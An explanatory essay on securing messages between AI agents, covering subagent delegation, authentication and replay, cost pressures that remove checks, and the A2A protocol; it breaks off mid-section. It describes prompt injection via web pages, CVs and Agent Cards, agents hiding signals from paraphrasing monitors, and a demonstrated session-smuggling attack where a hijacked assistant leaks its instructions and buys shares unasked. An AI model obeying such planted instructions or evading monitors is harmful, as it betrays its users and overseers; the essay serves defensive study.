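# Security of communication between AI agents, and how the push for efficiency makes it more urgent

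## How AI agents exchange messages and what a secure channel must guarantee

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions over several steps to complete a task. It might search the web, edit files, run programs or send email for a person or organisation, called its principal. Many agents now hand part of their work to other agents by sending a message that describes the job, and the other agent sends back a result. The security of agent communication concerns how an attacker might read, forge or alter those messages, or fill them with harmful instructions, and what developers can do about it. Developers are also trying to make the messages fewer, shorter and cheaper, and some of the steps they cut may have served as security checks.

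Software agents exchanged messages long before language models. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes KQML, a language of the early 1990s with fixed operations such as "ask" and "tell", and its successor FIPA-ACL, which gave every message formal fields for sender, receiver and content. Today's agents mostly write to each other in free text, sometimes inside a structured wrapper such as the one the Agent2Agent protocol provides. A single paragraph of free text can contain a request, a fact and a stranger's words, with nothing to mark which is which.

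### One bug, two agents and a web page

Suppose an online shop's software has started to crash whenever a customer picks a delivery date, and its developer asks a coding agent to find out why and fix it. This agent, the coordinator, reads the error message and traces the crash to a date library, a package of ready-made code that volunteers maintain and have recently changed. Reading the library's web pages to find out what changed would fill the coordinator's working memory with text it will never need again, so it starts a second agent, a subagent, to read them instead.

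Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents what the two agents send each other in its own software. The coordinator sends the subagent a single piece of text, the prompt. A new subagent normally starts with none of the earlier conversation, so the coordinator has to include whatever the job requires, such as file paths and error messages. In this example, the prompt might contain the shop's error message and a request to read the library's release notes and report what changed in version 4.

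The subagent then follows the loop that Sander and colleagues describe as typical for such systems: make a plan, act through a tool, look at the result, and plan again. It fetches the release notes, several thousand words by people the developer has never met, and perhaps follows a link or two. Then it reports that version 4 requires a time zone and tells the coordinator to add one to the line that reads the date. Only this final message goes back to the coordinator, while the page, the links and the intermediate steps stay inside the subagent. The coordinator edits the program, runs the tests and tells the developer that the bug is gone.

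The developer has seen only two messages, the original request and the closing note. No person read the prompt to the subagent, the web page or the report. By default the subagent runs in the background, and the coordinator may summarise the report in its own answer, so the developer may read a summary of a summary. A subagent can also start its own subagents, which adds more handoffs. The coordinator doesn't see the files a subagent reads. Anthropic reasonably lists this isolation as a benefit, since a coordinator that received every file would gain little by delegating. But it also leaves the coordinator without the evidence it would need to judge the report.

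### How a model reads a message

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Providers charge by the token, often at different rates for input and output, and OpenAI also bills for the reasoning tokens a model produces before its visible answer. If the release notes run to 3,000 words, the subagent uses roughly 4,000 input tokens to read them, while the coordinator uses about 100 to read a 75-word report.

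Before a model writes anything, it processes its whole input in a stage called prefill. For every token, it computes a key and a value, two sets of numbers that later steps use to work out how much each earlier part of the text bears on the next word. The model stores these in the KV cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time and, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains, computes a new key and value only for the latest token and looks up the rest. For long inputs, prefill takes the most computation, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the input's length. Many systems therefore keep the cache for text that recurs, such as an agent's standing instructions, a practice that *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls prefix caching.

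The cache is far bulkier than the text behind it. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

$$M = 2 \, L \, \ell \, d \, \frac{h_{kv}}{h} \, b$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, *L* is the number of layers in the model, *ℓ* the number of tokens, *d* the width of the model's internal representation, *h_kv/h* the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads (the parallel units that compare tokens), and *b* the bytes per number. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, this comes to about 4 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens. That is some 128 kilobytes for each token, against about four bytes for the same token as plain text.

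When the subagent sends its report as text, the coordinator's model has to run prefill on it, even though the subagent's model has already processed the same words. Some newer designs use latent communication, in which agents send internal states such as the cache itself. This avoids the repeated work, but people cannot read the messages.

When the coordinator acts, its input is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's request, the program's code and the subagent's report. Nothing in the computation reliably separates instructions from information. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with attacks on databases. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into web forms and had the database execute them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the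 command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything that came before.

The resulting attack is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. In the shop's case, somebody could add a line to the release notes telling any AI agent that reads them to recommend an extra package. Developers can make the attack harder by training models to prioritize their real instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that either will ever prevent it completely, and advises developers to use ordinary, predictable code to limit what the system can do, so that a successful injection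 achieves little.

### Six things that can fail

Security consists of several properties, and a system can have some without the others, as Rescorla and Korver (2003) explain in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for writers of internet standards. Six of these properties matter for the shop.

*Authentication* means checking who sent a message. Without it, any program that can reach the coordinator could send a report in the subagent's name, and the coordinator would edit the shop's code based on that report. *Integrity* means that a message has not changed since its sender produced it. Without it, somebody along the way could change one digit in the subagent's report, so that it recommends version 4.1 of the library, which has a known security hole, instead of version 4.2. Rescorla and Korver point out that integrity is of little use on its own, since an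 intact message may still have come from the attacker.

*Confidentiality* means that only the intended recipients can learn what a message contains. The coordinator copied an error message into its prompt, and error messages sometimes include passwords or customers' addresses. An eavesdropper who obtains that prompt can do harm without altering it.

*Authorization* is the decision about what a sender may ask for or do. It doesn't follow from authentication, though people often assume it does. For example, the subagent, whose only job was to read one page, might ask the coordinator to publish the new code to the live shop. If the coordinator publishes after confirming only that the request came from the subagent, it hasn't checked whether the subagent is allowed to decide on releases.

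A message can pass all of these tests and still do damage if it arrives twice. *Freshness* is protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Suppose the coordinator tells the agent that handles releases to install the fix in May, and in June the developer finds a fault in the fix and withdraws it. If the attacker then resends the May message, the release agent reinstalls the faulty code. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker can copy the message without understanding it.

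Last, an *audit record* is a lasting account of who sent what and what each agent then did. If the repaired shop begins sending orders to an unknown address and the coordinator kept only the subagent's report, the developer may never learn which web page the idea came from. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including a model's full input, output and tool use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. Such a record helps investigators afterwards, but it would not have stopped the coordinator from editing the code.

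### What TLS, a MAC and a signature prove

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the standard way to encrypt traffic between two computers, and websites use it for every address that begins with "https". According to *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), even an attacker who controls the whole network between the two computers cannot read the data or change it unnoticed. The client always verifies the server's identity, but the server verifies the client's only if the two sides set this up. When the subagent fetches the release notes, TLS proves that they came from the library's own website and arrived intact, but not that they are trustworthy. TLS also protects each connection separately, so a server that relays a message from one connection to the next can read and change it.

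TLS also has a faster mode that saves a round trip by letting a returning client send data in its first message. Rescorla warns that this early data has no guaranteed protection against replay between connections. An agent that sent "install the fix" this way would save a little time but weaken the guarantee that the message is fresh, unless the receiver could detect duplicates itself.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag sent with a message. The sender computes it from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, who holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the two tags. A match assures the receiver of the message's integrity and its source, according to *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. Because both parties hold the key, either could have produced the tag, and an outsider can't tell which of them did.

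A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. The signer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can therefore show a third party that the signer produced the message, which makes signatures useful for audit records between companies. This proof depends on the private key staying secret, and Rescorla and Korver observe that a signer who wants to back out can always claim that somebody stole the key.

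A MAC or signature alone does not prevent replay, because the tag or signature on a copied message is still valid. The sender also has to include something like a serial number or an expiry time in the protected part of the message, and the receiver has to check it. None of these tools checks whether the content of a message is correct. If the subagent misreads the release notes, its signature on the mistaken report is still valid.

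### Three attackers

An on-path attacker can read or change messages between two agents but controls neither of them. TLS is designed to stop this attacker. Rescorla and Korver describe the usual internet threat model, which assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel but that the machines at both ends are uncompromised. If the coordinator and the subagent run inside one program, an outsider can intercept little of what passes between them. The on-path attacker matters more when the agents belong to different companies or a relay carries their messages.

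An attacker who controls an agent is much harder to defend against, because a compromised endpoint has its own valid keys, so its messages decrypt properly and its signatures verify. Rescorla and Korver call protection in this case "extraordinarily difficult", but say that good design can limit the damage. For example, the developer could give the subagent tools for reading but not for writing. In Anthropic's software, a tool that the developer leaves off the list is absent from the subagent's session. This restricts what a hostile subagent can do directly, but the subagent can still put anything in its report.

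The remaining attacker only plants text that an agent will read. This attacker needs no position on the network or stolen key, only the ability to edit a web page or comment on one. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, similarly distinguish between the risks from compromised agents and the risks from malicious users and environments. An attacker who plants text has less control, because they cannot write the subagent's report and the model may ignore the planted text. But far more people can try it, and when it works, the coordinator receives a harmful report from an agent whose software and keys nobody has tampered with.

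Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code scan a subagent's final message before the coordinator reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the software's control tags or the start of a new conversation turn, and it flags mentions of permission settings. It never removes or rewords anything. A plain English recommendation to install a harmful package matches none of these patterns and would pass through unchanged.

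David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A read-only subagent nearly satisfies this rule. The coordinator does not, because it receives the volunteers' words through the report and can edit the shop's code. Under the rule, the developer would have to remove the coordinator's editing access once it had read the report, and it could then no longer make the repair.

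## Why cheaper messaging is said to make security more urgent

The shop's developer could have read the subagent's report before the coordinator changed any code. That might have taken ten minutes, and saving those minutes was the reason for using agents in the first place. Many security checks sit inside work that somebody would rather stop paying for. The claim that cheaper messaging makes security more urgent starts from there, and it rests on four premises:

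1. Agents that work together exchange many messages, and every message costs something.
2. To cut the cost, developers connect agents by default, stop asking people to review the messages, let agents share internal state, shorten what they send, and grant permissions that stay in force.
3. Each of these savings can remove a check that protected the system, sometimes one that nobody had thought of as a security measure.
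4. The check does not come back unless somebody builds a replacement.

If all four premises are true, the need for deliberate protection grows as messaging gets cheaper. The argument is weakest at the word "can" in the third premise. A saving might leave every useful check in place, or remove one that never caught anything, so whether the conclusion holds depends largely on what each saving removes.

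| Saving | What it saves | Check that may go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting agents by default | Engineers' time | Somebody's decision to trust this particular partner |
| No human review | Reviewers' time | A person reading the message before an agent acts on it |
| Sharing internal state | Computation | A record that people and scanning software can read |
| Shorter messages | Computation | The reasons and sources behind a result |
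| Standing permissions | The user's time | A fresh decision on each request |

Shared state and shorter messages mainly save computation, while the other three save people's time, so token counts are a poor measure of their benefit. The first row concerns Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in April 2025 and that lets agents from different companies hand each other work. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) says that developers previously had to write custom code for every pairing, which for eight companies' agents would mean 28 separate connections. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* promised that connecting agents would raise their autonomy and productivity "while lowering long-term costs". Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) also says that such standards are meant to reduce the need for custom connections. But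 an engineer who writes a connection by hand at least has an occasion to ask who is at the other end.

### What eight agents would pay

Suppose eight agents work on a problem for ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes one message of 500 tokens and sends it to the other seven. Together they write 8 × 500 × 10 = 40,000 tokens. Each message has seven readers, so together they read 8 × 7 × 500 × 10 = 280,000 tokens. With *N* agents, the number of tokens written grows in proportion to *N*, and the number read grows in proportion to *N*(*N* − 1). Going from eight agents to sixteen doubles the writing and more than quadruples the reading.

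This counts each message once per reader, but an agent's software usually feeds earlier messages back into the model at every turn. If each agent rereads everything it has received, the total becomes 8 × 7 × 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1.54 million tokens. Prefix caching can avoid much of the repeated computation.

A model normally needs about 500 passes to write a 500-token message, because each token depends on the one before. The receiving model can process all 500 tokens in parallel, in a step called prefill. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, estimates that using text roughly doubles the computation a message requires, because the receiving model performs about as many operations to read it as the sending model did to write it.

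That estimate applies to operations with a single receiver. With seven receivers, the operations come to about eight times those of writing alone. Reading usually far less than doubles the waiting time, because each model reads a message's tokens in parallel and the seven receivers can work simultaneously. The added monetary cost depends on token prices. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, one receiver adds 20% to the bill and seven add 140%.

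A developer who wants faster answers should therefore make the agents write less, while one who wants a smaller bill may gain more by having fewer agents read each message. Reducing the number of readers leaves fewer agents that can leak a message, but shortening the message may leave out evidence needed by the agent that has to act on it.

### Overheads that people have measured

Agents working in a team seldom send every message to everyone. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), worker agents could message anyone, but they sent the lead agent 6.8 to 14.2 messages per task and each other at most 0.7. An extra instruction to treat the other agents as collaborators raised messages between workers only to 1.0 per task. If seven workers each send one lead ten 500-token reports, they write 35,000 tokens and the lead reads 35,000, an eighth of the reading in the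 example above.

Messaging didn't reliably help these teams either. It made no difference to the results of teams built on a model called Sol and lowered the score of teams built on another model, Luna, by 7.1 points. The software rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, usually because the worker had put the recipient's name in the wrong field or written to an agent that didn't exist. A developer who saw those results might switch messaging off.

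Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Older figures from Anthropic show that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. These figures don't count messages between agents separately. Part of the overhead comes from giving several agents copies of the same background material, although Anthropic has also seen teams whose agents spent more tokens on coordinating than on the work.

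Messaging also takes time. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) compared ways of spreading notes among drones run by language-model agents. Missions took longest when notes spread without restriction. Transmission explained only part of the delay, and a substantial share of the time went on assembling each agent's input, deciding what to forward and checking for duplicates.

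So premise 1 holds for only some designs. The scale of token use gives premise 2 some support. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. It also describes an industry shifting its focus from adding computing power to using tokens more efficiently. However, the OpenRouter total covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic agents sent to each other.

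Developers can also respond to high costs by using fewer agents. Anthropic advises starting with one, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends the simplest pattern that could work. Using fewer agents leaves fewer handoffs to protect, so in this case the pressure to cut costs reduces the security problem. But extra tokens often improve results. In the older Anthropic figures, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, which gives developers a reason to keep the additional agents and look for savings elsewhere.

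### How experts rank the subject, and why

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report a survey they ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 replied between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Respondents scored each area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score.

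Multi-agent security ranked eighth, with a score of 18.29 out of 25. Seven people gave its importance an average rating of 4.57, and six gave its tractability an average of 4.00. All six areas in the multi-agent interactions category ranked in the top 18.

Seven raters are very few. Respondents chose the fields they knew, so most of these scores presumably came from people who work on multi-agent systems. Only 76 of the 105 areas received enough ratings to be ranked. The description of multi-agent security they saw covers much more than messages. It mentions secure communication protocols as one possible defence, but it also covers whether a few malicious agents can destabilise a large group and whether agents pick up shared weaknesses by training on each other's data. Another area, "mechanism design and multi-agent communication", ranked 64th. It deals with incentives and the languages agents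 develop among themselves rather than with attacks, but a reader who looked only for the word "communication" would get the opposite impression of what experts want.

The survey also closed five weeks before Google announced A2A, today's standard for connecting agents, so respondents were not reacting to it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a more recent research agenda (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026), calls for the security of interacting agents to become its own field, mainly because agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One example is an experiment in which Jones and colleagues split harmful programming tasks between a strong model that refuses dangerous requests and a weak one whose safeguards they had bypassed. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

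The agenda covers the design of the agents' environment, the origin of data, protocols, monitoring, containment, and tracing an attack to its source. For protocols, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues would like to borrow tools from cryptography, such as commitment schemes, which let an agent fix a plan now and reveal it later without being able to change it. They think it is unclear how to apply these tools to agents that communicate in free text. They also warn that agent protocols may be vulnerable to old attacks on communication, such as replay, a risk they think people rarely stress.

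OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" in its list for agentic applications, released in December 2025. It is the seventh of ten entries; the first is the hijacking of an agent's goals.

All of this shows that specialists take the subject seriously, but not that they do so because messaging is becoming more efficient. The IAPS questionnaire had no question about that, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues base their argument on threats that arise from interaction, which would exist even if agents communicated inefficiently.

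The efficiency argument itself has less support, and different papers support different parts of it. Liu comes closest to stating it, though only for one of the five savings. Text messages double as an audit log, and agents that switch to latent communication lose that log in exchange for speed, so Liu lists secure latent channels among the problems for future research. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that when developers optimise for speed or engagement, users become more likely to accept unsafe defaults, skip verification and disclose sensitive information. A paper by He and colleagues warns that rigid defences can themselves use up tokens, which is a reason to expect pressure to cut them back. These are arguments about mechanisms, and none includes a measurement of how often a saving has led to a breach.

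### Four objections

**Little of this traffic passes between companies yet.** If most agents talk only to agents run by the same company, an outsider has few messages to intercept. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and Microsoft and Amazon had added it to their cloud platforms. The foundation also reports production use in areas such as insurance and supply chains. But a company can support a standard without sending much over it, so these figures don't show how much traffic passes between companies. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data describes users who still build agents for single tasks. Emerton relies heavily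 on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, but so far makes little use of A2A.

A picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 article gives a lower figure, that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, but does not name the firms or give the basis for the count. They could be model developers or, since the article deals partly with advertising, companies that sell advertising software. Until the firms are identified, the figure is no guide to adoption in general.

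Security problems can arise even when agents exchange messages only within one company. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents of their own assistant behind the A2A protocol. They found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, which left a gap in authorization. It also did not carry enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it, which left a gap in the audit record. The engineers would still choose A2A again. There is also a case for addressing security early, because a protocol is easier to change while few systems depend on it. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation still had security and deployment best practices on its roadmap for A2A.

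Cryptography usually takes very little computation compared with running a model. A model with 8 billion parameters performs very roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so it needs about 8 trillion operations to read a 500-token message. Encrypting and signing the same message, which is about two kilobytes, takes perhaps a million. Leaving out encryption to save computation is therefore a mistake, and making agents more efficient doesn't require it.

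The most burdensome checks are those that examine what a message means. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team of agents wrote simple computer games while researchers had every message paraphrased to stop the agents from hiding signals in their choice of words. Without paraphrasing, 15 of 50 attempts succeeded. With it, only 4 did, or 3 when the paraphrasing took context into account, and some hidden channels still survived. Few developers would keep a defence that disrupted the work this much. Other checks on content are less disruptive. In a travel-planning experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also describe, a set of filters cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2% while still letting the assistant complete complex tasks. The objection therefore narrows the argument to the claim that efficiency threatens review,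 permissions and the inspection of content much more than it threatens encryption.

**Sending less can reduce exposure.** One of the filters in the travel experiment withheld any personal information the task did not require. The shop's coordinator would have been safer, and its prompt shorter, if it had left the passwords out of the error message. Pruning redundant messages can also weaken some attacks. I see no general reply to this objection, because some cuts do reduce exposure.

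Cutting content from messages can help or harm security, depending on what is removed. Leaving out a password improves security with no downside, but leaving out the web page behind a recommendation removes the coordinator's only way to check that recommendation. Premise 3 is therefore true of some cuts but not as a general rule.

**Insecure agents may matter more than insecure channels.** Protecting the channel does not stop a compromised agent or planted text. OWASP ranks hijacked goals first and insecure communication seventh, which fits this view. The IAPS scores are evidence against it, because defences against prompt injection and similar attacks ranked only 51st, but only four people rated those defences.

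The two problems are hard to separate because a hijacked agent reaches the others through messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image could infect up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million. Efficient connections between agents make this kind of spread easier. Encrypting them would not slow it down, but limiting what one agent can make another do might.

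## Agent2Agent: a common standard for agents from different companies

Limiting what one agent can make another do is harder when different companies run them, because neither company controls the other's software. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for communication between such agents. Suppose the shop's developer wants an outside check of the repaired delivery-date page before releasing it. A testing company runs an agent that uses a shop's website as a customer would and reports what breaks. The shop's coordinator could hire that agent for an afternoon, provided both sides use the same format for requests and results.

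### What the standard saves

With custom code for every pairing, the number of connections that *n* agents could need is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

or 190 for twenty agents. With A2A, each agent needs one implementation of the protocol, which makes twenty. *Understanding A2A*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes teams that spend weeks writing connecting code while the bugs multiply.

The formula gives an upper limit, since few agents need to work with all the others. If each of the twenty had only four partners, they would need 40 custom connections, and the standard would halve the work instead of cutting it by nine-tenths.

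The standard also saves only the work of writing code. Under A2A, a client still obtains its password or key for each partner outside the protocol, so twenty agents that all work together could still need 190 separate access arrangements. A person may decide whether to trust a partner while making each arrangement, and A2A would then leave that check in place. The check is lost if an agent accepts callers without credentials, or if software issues the credentials automatically. The project presents the lack of human involvement as an advantage. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), agents can now read each other's descriptions and delegate tasks "without manual intervention".

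Custom connections were not necessarily safer. Developers who write 190 of them could get encryption or authentication wrong in each one, whereas users of a standard can share one well-examined library. But a flaw in a shared library affects everyone who uses it.

### How A2A reached version 1.0, and how it differs from MCP

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and on 23 June donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). In August 2025, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 of A2A came out in March 2026. In August 2026, Axios reported that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

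Version 1.0 still appears to be current. *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), from MuleSoft, which makes software that links business systems, list it as the supported version on 2 November 2026. MuleSoft had upgraded from version 0.3 only three months earlier. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide, reports that the project's JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 in July and that the toolkits can still communicate with agents on 0.3. Some agents now in use therefore probably follow the older rules.

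MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to another agent. The two often work together. For example, the testing agent might use MCP to operate a web browser and A2A to send its findings to the shop. An MCP server generally runs fixed code and handles each request separately, while an agent behind A2A can remember the conversation and use a language model to adapt what it writes next. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that this difference matters for security.

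### One job under version 1.0

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules. Much of A2A's security depends on whether a rule says "must", "should" or "may". As is usual in internet standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for a good reason, and "may" marks an option.

**Fetching the Agent Card.** The coordinator first needs the testing agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable description that the testing company must publish. The coordinator can look for it at a fixed location on the company's website or in a catalogue of agents, or the developer can enter its address by hand. The card must give the agent's name, description, version, contact addresses and skills, along with the kinds of content the agent accepts and returns. The card doesn't have to name the company that runs the agent.

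Production systems must encrypt their traffic, and clients should check the server's TLS certificate. Signing the card is optional, but if it is signed, the client should verify at least one signature before trusting the card. AG2's *card signing*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, explains that TLS protects a single connection, while a signature stays with the card when a catalogue passes it on or a client stores it. That is useful because clients should keep a copy to avoid repeated downloads.

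A signature on a card is reliable only if the client checks it with a key it has good reason to trust. The signature's header may include a web address for the public key. If the client trusts whatever key it finds there, a forger can sign a false card, link to their own public key and pass the check. A client can avoid this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which the specification allows but does not require.

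The card can list how callers must identify themselves, but the list is optional. Version 1.0 supports five methods. The simplest is an API key, a secret string that the client sends with each request. Others include OAuth 2.0, in which a separate server issues a token with limited permissions, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

The coordinator might have received its key when the developer signed up with the testing company. It sends that key with every request. The testing company's server must authenticate each request and check that the caller is allowed to make it, but the specification leaves the permission rules to the company. The server must also hide other customers' tasks. It should answer a request for another customer's task the same way it answers a request for one that doesn't exist.

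These checks identify the calling system, which may act for many people. The testing company can tell that the shop's coordinator made the request, but not whether the developer or a trainee asked for it. Eon's engineers found this authorization gap in production.

The coordinator now sends its request, for example to test whether customers can choose a delivery date. The message must have an identifier, a role showing which side wrote it, and at least one part, which can be text, a file, a link or structured data. It has no standard field for a signature, though developers could add one through an extension. Without one, only TLS protects the message's integrity, so a relay could change it.

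Protection against replay is optional too, because the receiving agent doesn't have to use the identifier to recognise duplicates. A repeated test run would only waste some money, but a replayed order to install the withdrawn fix would do more harm.

The testing agent can answer a simple request directly. For longer work it creates a task, which moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The task can also pause while the testing agent waits for more input or authorization. By default, the coordinator's request stays open until the task ends or pauses. The coordinator can instead check the status periodically, receive a stream of updates, or register a webhook, an address of its own where the testing agent sends notifications.

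For a test that takes hours, a webhook saves the coordinator from asking repeatedly or keeping a connection open, but attackers could exploit it in two ways. Anyone who learns the webhook's address could send the shop a false notice that the tests have passed. A malicious customer could also register an address inside the testing company's network to make the testing agent contact machines that outsiders cannot reach. Agents should reject internal addresses. They must also attach any credentials the client specified for its notifications, but the client does not have to specify any.

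The specification is inconsistent about what the client has to check. One passage requires the client to confirm that a notification concerns an expected task and only recommends verifying the source, while another does the reverse. A developer who implements only what one passage requires will leave out a useful check.

**Supplying credentials mid-task.** Halfway through the task, the testing agent discovers that the shop's trial site needs a password. It changes the task's state to "authorization required" and must explain what it needs, unless the two sides have already settled the details. The password should then go directly to the testing agent through a separate secure channel.

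The separate channel matters most when several agents form a chain. Suppose the testing agent has passed part of the work to a third agent, which needs the password. The third agent's request can travel back through the testing agent to the coordinator. If the password returns by the same route, the testing agent can read it. Developers may still agree to send credentials this way, but the specification recommends encrypting them and making them usable only by the agent that requested them.

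The specification does not define what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how anybody revokes it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes this as a deliberate limit on the specification's scope. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out the gap because it offers an identity layer that would fill it. Still, if the developer supplies an administrator's password, nothing in A2A prevents the testing agent from using it again next month.

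**Receiving the result.** The testing agent should return its report as an artifact, the protocol's term for a finished output. An artifact must have an identifier and some content, but it doesn't have to include evidence. One of the specification's example extensions attaches sources to a result, which would help with the missing provenance that Eon's engineers also reported, but both agents would have to support it.

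A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. This protects the testing company's methods, but the coordinator cannot tell from the protocol whether the testing agent even opened the shop's website. The testing agent also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so a shop that wants a dependable audit record has to keep its own.

### False and altered Agent Cards

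The coordinator relies on the card before it has worked with the agent. AG2 explains that an attacker who alters the card can send the coordinator to a different server, remove the requirement to authenticate, or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. In the shop's case, the coordinator might send its key and the details of an unreleased page to the attacker. A signature prevents this if the client requires one and checks it with a key it already trusts.

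A signature gives much less protection when the attacker publishes the card openly. Unit 42 lists four such threats but does not demonstrate them. An attacker can publish an agent whose name closely resembles that of a trusted one. A trusted agent can later turn malicious and update its card. A card's description can contain a prompt injection, and its skills or examples can lead clients to reveal private context or credentials. In all four cases, the publisher can sign the card with its own valid key. The signature shows who published the card, which helps only if the client knows which publisher to expect.

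Hidden instructions are hard to exclude because the description is required free text, meant partly to help other agents understand what the agent does. If the coordinator's model reads ten cards to choose a tester, it reads text from ten unfamiliar sources before it has chosen one. Ordinary code could extract the addresses and authentication requirements, but it would struggle to judge from the descriptions which tester suits the job.

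The developer can avoid most of this risk by approving a short list of partners in advance and entering their addresses by hand. According to A2A's documentation on *agent discovery*, clients with fixed settings cannot look for new agents as needed, and somebody has to update them when a card changes. This is some of the manual work the standard was supposed to remove, but I think it is worth doing for a shop with three or four regular partners. A marketplace with thousands of agents would need another way to decide which ones to trust.

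A truthful card can also disclose too much, such as the address of an internal system or a description of a sensitive skill. The discovery documentation suggests keeping such details in an extended card that only authenticated callers can fetch. The specification is stricter and advises against including internal addresses even in the extended card. The stricter advice seems better, since an authenticated partner may still be malicious.

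### How a hired agent made its client buy shares

A remote agent often needs to ask questions before it can finish a job, and A2A allows this. A malicious agent can exploit this in an attack that Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling. After the client sends an ordinary request, the malicious agent inserts extra questions or instructions while the task is open. It then returns the answer the client wanted, so nothing appears to have gone wrong.

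Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with two agents. A financial assistant had access to a customer's investments and could buy shares. It delegated research to a second agent, which the attacker controlled.

In one demonstration, the customer asked for their investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research agent, which responded with a series of harmless-looking questions. The assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and its whole conversation with the customer. Its activity log has 17 entries between the original query and the final result, but in a typical commercial product the customer would have seen only the briefing.

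In the other demonstration, the research agent added its own "processing requirements" to the job. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares the customer hadn't asked for. The research agent still delivered the news summary.

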